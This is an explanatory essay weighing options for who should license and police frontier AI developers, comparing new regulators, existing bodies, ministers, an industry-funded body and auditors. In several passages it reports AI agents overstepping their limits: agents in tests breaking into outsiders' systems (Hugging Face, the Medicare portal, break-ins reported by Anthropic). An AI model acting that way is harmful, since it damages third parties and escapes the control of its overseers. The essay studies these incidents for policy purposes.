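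An AI regulator would also need to use its licensing powers before it had proof of harm. A water agency can often wait for a laboratory result before closing a factory, because a few more days of pollution will rarely be disastrous. An AI regulator might have to suspend a training run because of one worrying test, even though the test could be wrong. In the earlier example of a licensed training run, a two-week suspension cost about £5 million. If one suspension in 20 prevented an accident, each accident prevented would cost about £100 million. That would be worth paying to prevent a catastrophe, but far too much to prevent a week of bad financial advice, so the regulator would need a different standard of proof for each.

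## A new regulator or existing bodies?

Someone has to decide whether one worrying test result justifies stopping a training run. Politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed five options for who should hold such powers, and many of their plans combine two or more.

| Who would hold the powers | Example | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator for AI alone | ControlAI's licensing scheme | Grant and revoke licences, inspect companies |
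| Existing regulators | The UK's current approach | Apply each industry's rules to its use of AI |
| A minister | The British superintelligence bill | Order inspections and suspensions |
| An industry-funded body under public supervision | A plan from the head of Google DeepMind | Test models before release, and later keep failing ones off the market |
| Outside auditors | The FRONTIER Act | Examine a company's records and report on its safety practices |

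### Leaving AI to existing regulators

Existing regulators understand the industries that use AI. A medical regulator knows how many missed tumours would make a scan-reading program unacceptable, and a bank regulator knows what an unfair loan decision looks like. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* makes this its main argument against a new agency. The technical knowledge behind AI is much the same everywhere, but judging a self-driving car takes very different knowledge from judging a music generator, and dozens of American agencies already have the expertise in their own fields. Several can also recall dangerous products. R Street fears that an agency covering every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy and taking over decisions that belong to Congress.

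Some senators also want to use an existing body, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Their measure would have it enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Britain already leaves most AI regulation to existing bodies, but has given them little money for it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) reports that the government had set aside £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for its AI institute until the end of the decade. If ten regulators shared the £10 million equally, each could hire ten specialists at £100,000 for one year. Some uses, such as educational software, had no regulator.

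Australia chose a similar approach in December 2025, when its government decided to rely mainly on existing laws and set up an institute to advise regulators. It may be reconsidering, as Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning a crackdown after an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal.

A hospital or bank regulator also has no authority over a developer that hasn't yet sold its model to a hospital or bank, and more money wouldn't change that. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, no customer was involved. Even after release, regulating a model through its customers can be inefficient. Suppose 5,000 businesses use a model that people can easily trick into helping them hack. Regulators could tell all 5,000 to guard against this, or one regulator could tell the developer to fix it. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at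 the model level* that businesses using a model usually have neither the expertise nor the access to fix it.

### A regulator for AI alone

Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, wants a new regulator for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Existing bodies would still regulate how people use AI. This answers much of R Street's objection, because the new regulator would specialise in testing frontier models and wouldn't need expertise in fields such as mortgages.

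Few governments have that expertise in a body with enforcement powers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no American agency was well placed to audit AI systems. The Stanford group nevertheless advised against a new "super-agency". They preferred to start by requiring companies to report harmful incidents and finding ways to supervise private auditors.

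They were cautious partly because they doubted the danger. They compared the alarm over chatbots and biological weapons with a similar alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, which came to little. That comparison looks weaker now that AI agents have broken into real organisations' computers. Their practical worries still apply, especially that regulators would be asked to enforce standards that experts don't agree on.

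Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, wants a new agency but opposes licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he draws on his experience of overseeing more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters at first had to serve the public in return for their licences, but over the years they persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those duties. The licences remained valuable because they kept competitors out. Wheeler would have the agency set standards for the effects of all AI products, whatever their size, and punish companies that broke them. His plan, like others that rely on punishing harm afterwards, is better suited to fraud and discrimination than to a catastrophe.

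What happened to the broadcasters' duties is an example of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. R Street thinks single-industry agencies are the most vulnerable, because they and the leading companies both dislike disruption. A rule can favour those companies without appearing to. Compliance costs of £5 million a year would be 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends £10 billion, but a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends £20 million.

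The AI Now Institute also fears regulatory capture but is more open to a new agency. It likes the idea of making companies show that their products are safe before release, as drug makers must. But it warns that companies could turn certification into a box-ticking exercise, and that a new agency could distract from enforcing existing laws.

Keeping the powers in existing agencies wouldn't prevent capture either. The US Federal Aviation Administration was decades old when it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could reduce the risk of capture by limiting its staff's freedom to take jobs at companies they had inspected, but that would make it harder to recruit people who knew how those companies worked.

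Pay is a more immediate obstacle, since AI companies can offer far more than the civil service. A compulsory levy on those companies would help. If six companies each spent $10 billion a year on development, a charge of 0.5% would raise $300 million. The regulator could hire 200 specialists at $500,000 each and still have $200 million left, enough to rent about 11,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour each. The companies would fund the regulator but wouldn't control its budget, because the law would set the charge. Compulsory fees already fund Britain's main financial regulator.

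Setting up a new agency doesn't have to be slow, and writing the rules can take longer. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. Britain gave its online safety law to Ofcom, an existing regulator, in October 2023, but the first major duties on illegal content didn't take effect until March 2025.

### Should Britain's AI institute become the regulator?

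ControlAI would give licensing powers to the UK's AI Security Institute, which already employs people who test frontier models, so this would save years of recruiting. The Tony Blair Institute argues against it because companies cooperate with the AI Security Institute as a trusted technical adviser, and might share less if it could punish them. The Tony Blair Institute would rather make the AI Security Institute legally independent, like the bodies that set measurement standards, and have it develop tests for others to use. It cautions that the government promised independence to another advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and never delivered it.

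Ritchie also wants to keep the institute separate, but thinks Britain needs a regulator too. The institute can't make a company hand over a model, and it can only advise if it finds a serious danger. Ritchie doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. A company that ignored a warning from the institute might later face a negligence claim, so as models become more dangerous, companies might prefer not to be warned.

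If the two bodies are kept apart, the regulator might have to rediscover a danger that the institute already knew about, because Ritchie would strictly limit what the institute could tell it. An exception for serious and urgent dangers would reduce that risk. Companies might then share a little less with the institute, but the purpose of a regulator is to avoid depending on their goodwill.

The hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 harmed outsiders is another reason to keep the institute separate from the regulator. The institute was running the exercise, so if it had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate its own conduct as well as Anthropic's.

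### How the EU divides the work

The EU combines a new central body with national ones. The Commission's AI Office has sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities mostly oversee the products that companies build with those models, and a country can assign banks or the police to a different authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

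Suppose a Spanish bank builds a loan adviser on an American company's model. The AI Office would deal with a dangerous flaw in the model, and the Spanish authorities with the bank's product. A Spanish data protection authority could also investigate if the product misused customers' information. If the European Parliament used the same model to screen job applicants, the European Data Protection Supervisor would be responsible. Each body would work on something it understood. But the bank and the developer could blame each other, and the authorities would have to share evidence to find out who was right.

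Every EU member state was supposed to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission's list had contacts for only 8 of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A country missing from the list may still have had an authority at work, but a company or victim would have had trouble finding it.

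The AI Office was ready sooner. It had more than 125 staff in 2025 and spent the following year talking to developers about compliance and collecting information from them. According to Wilson Sonsini, since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, order changes, have a model withdrawn in serious cases, and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

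This comparison is unfair to national authorities, because setting up one body is easier than setting up 27. It is also weak evidence of which level enforces the law better. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and the main rules for high-risk products, which will give national authorities much of their work, start in December 2027 at the earliest.

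The Commission wanted more centralisation before it had those results. In November 2025 it proposed that the AI Office also supervise products whose maker had built the underlying model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. One authority would then be responsible for both a chatbot and its model if the same company made them.

Italy's experience supports the case for clearer responsibilities. Two of its authorities took conflicting approaches to DeepSeek, and an Italian fine against OpenAI failed on jurisdictional grounds.

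### Giving the powers to a minister

The British superintelligence bill gives its main powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate them. A minister can act from the day the law takes effect, sooner than any of the other four options could be ready. Ministers can also see secret intelligence and have to answer to Parliament for mistakes.

But ministers change often and have other aims. Eight different people served as Home Secretary between August 2016 and the end of 2025. A minister's government may also be seeking investment from AI companies, or the minister may want to look tough just before an election.

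Politicians in the United States have had to improvise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted last summer that leaving AI companies entirely alone wouldn't work. They had intervened twice because they feared hacking, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Claims Journal reported that both companies called the government's demands excessive for the problems it had found. A minister with published criteria and a duty to give reasons would be more predictable, but would still need experts to judge the evidence.

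The Tony Blair Institute treats ministerial control as a possible stopgap while the government decides whether to create a regulator for frontier AI. Ministerial control makes sense for ordering a dangerous project to stop, but it would be a poor way to handle routine licences, since a minister would have little time to read the test results.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees fund it. FINRA can inspect, fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

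In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive proposed a similar body for AI (Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of its funding. It would use regularly updated tests to decide which models counted as frontier models, so a very capable model would be subject to review even if its developer had used little compute.

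At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Public supervision would help, because companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could be accused of breaking competition law.

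The Trump administration was working on something similar. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The president had not yet reviewed the plan, and officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or what it would test.

Industry funding could attract good staff and pay for expensive tests, but it could also give companies influence over their examiner. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this risk to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public than industry members on its board, but public members can have conflicts of interest too.

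An AI version of FINRA would depend more on each member's funding. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and could easily absorb the loss of one of average size. If six AI companies paid equal shares of a $300 million budget, losing one during the voluntary stage would cut the budget by $50 million. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who decide what counts as safe.

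The article raises problems that did not arise in regulating stockbrokers. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Allied governments might also hesitate to accept the judgments of an American body funded by American companies.

Some companies object too. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Shortly afterwards, in September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier,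 which would protect most start-ups, but not a company like Cohere if it reached the frontier.

Any power to keep a model off the market would need a law and probably a quick government review. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body may not be allowed to use such power on its own. A developer that failed its tests would probably make the same argument.

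### The White House Accord and its auditors

What Trump signed in September was much lighter than the plan for a regulator. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies that build frontier models to set up four layers of protection, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other people's systems
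- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

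A government task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and in December it agreed on dates with the six companies. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC during Trump's first term.

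Private auditors can start quickly, without a new agency, and can pay enough to hire specialists. Their access to several companies could also help them recognise bad practice. But under the accord, an auditor that finds a dangerous model can only report it to a committee of the company's own board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect that board. A company can also replace an auditor it finds too strict.

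Guha and colleagues consider auditors' independence notoriously hard to guarantee, and the Gujarat trial showed how much difference it makes when the regulator assigns and checks the auditors. The EU will use private assessors called notified bodies for some high-risk AI products, as it already does for medical devices. One such body in Germany, whose inspectors usually announced their visits, approved a French company's quality controls for years while the company secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

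Congress may eventually give the auditors some legal backing. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Since the November elections, Senate Democrats have been debating how to legislate quickly, and one senator has proposed a special committee on AI, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026). A committee could write a law creating a regulator, but it couldn't license or inspect anyone itself.

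### Evidence that would favour one design

Governments could start by asking, for each serious incident so far, which existing body had the power to prevent it and whether that body had the staff to do so. If most incidents involved a bank, hospital or other regulated business using AI badly, the best response would be to strengthen existing regulators. The attack on Hugging Face and the four break-ins that Anthropic has reported all began in tests of the models, which supports the case for a body with authority over developers. But these are only a few cases, companies chose which incidents to disclose, and harmful uses may go unnoticed.

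The accord will put auditors to the test in 2027. A government laboratory could repeat some of their work without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If the laboratory reached the same conclusions, and the companies fixed the problems the auditors had found, a new inspectorate would be harder to justify. If auditors passed companies whose controls the laboratory could easily defeat, the government should at least choose and pay the auditors itself.

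An industry-funded body would be harder to judge by its results. If it reviewed 20 models and delayed none, all 20 might be safe, or the body might be afraid of the companies that paid for it. Planting a few deliberately weakened models among those it tested would help show which, as long as the examiners couldn't identify them.

For Europe, the most useful comparison will be possible after December 2027, when national authorities start enforcing the rules for high-risk products. Researchers could send the same complaint to the authorities in all 27 EU countries and record how long each took to act and what it decided. Large differences would support giving more of the work to the AI Office. If the decisions were prompt and similar, the authorities' knowledge of local businesses would be a good reason to leave the work with them.
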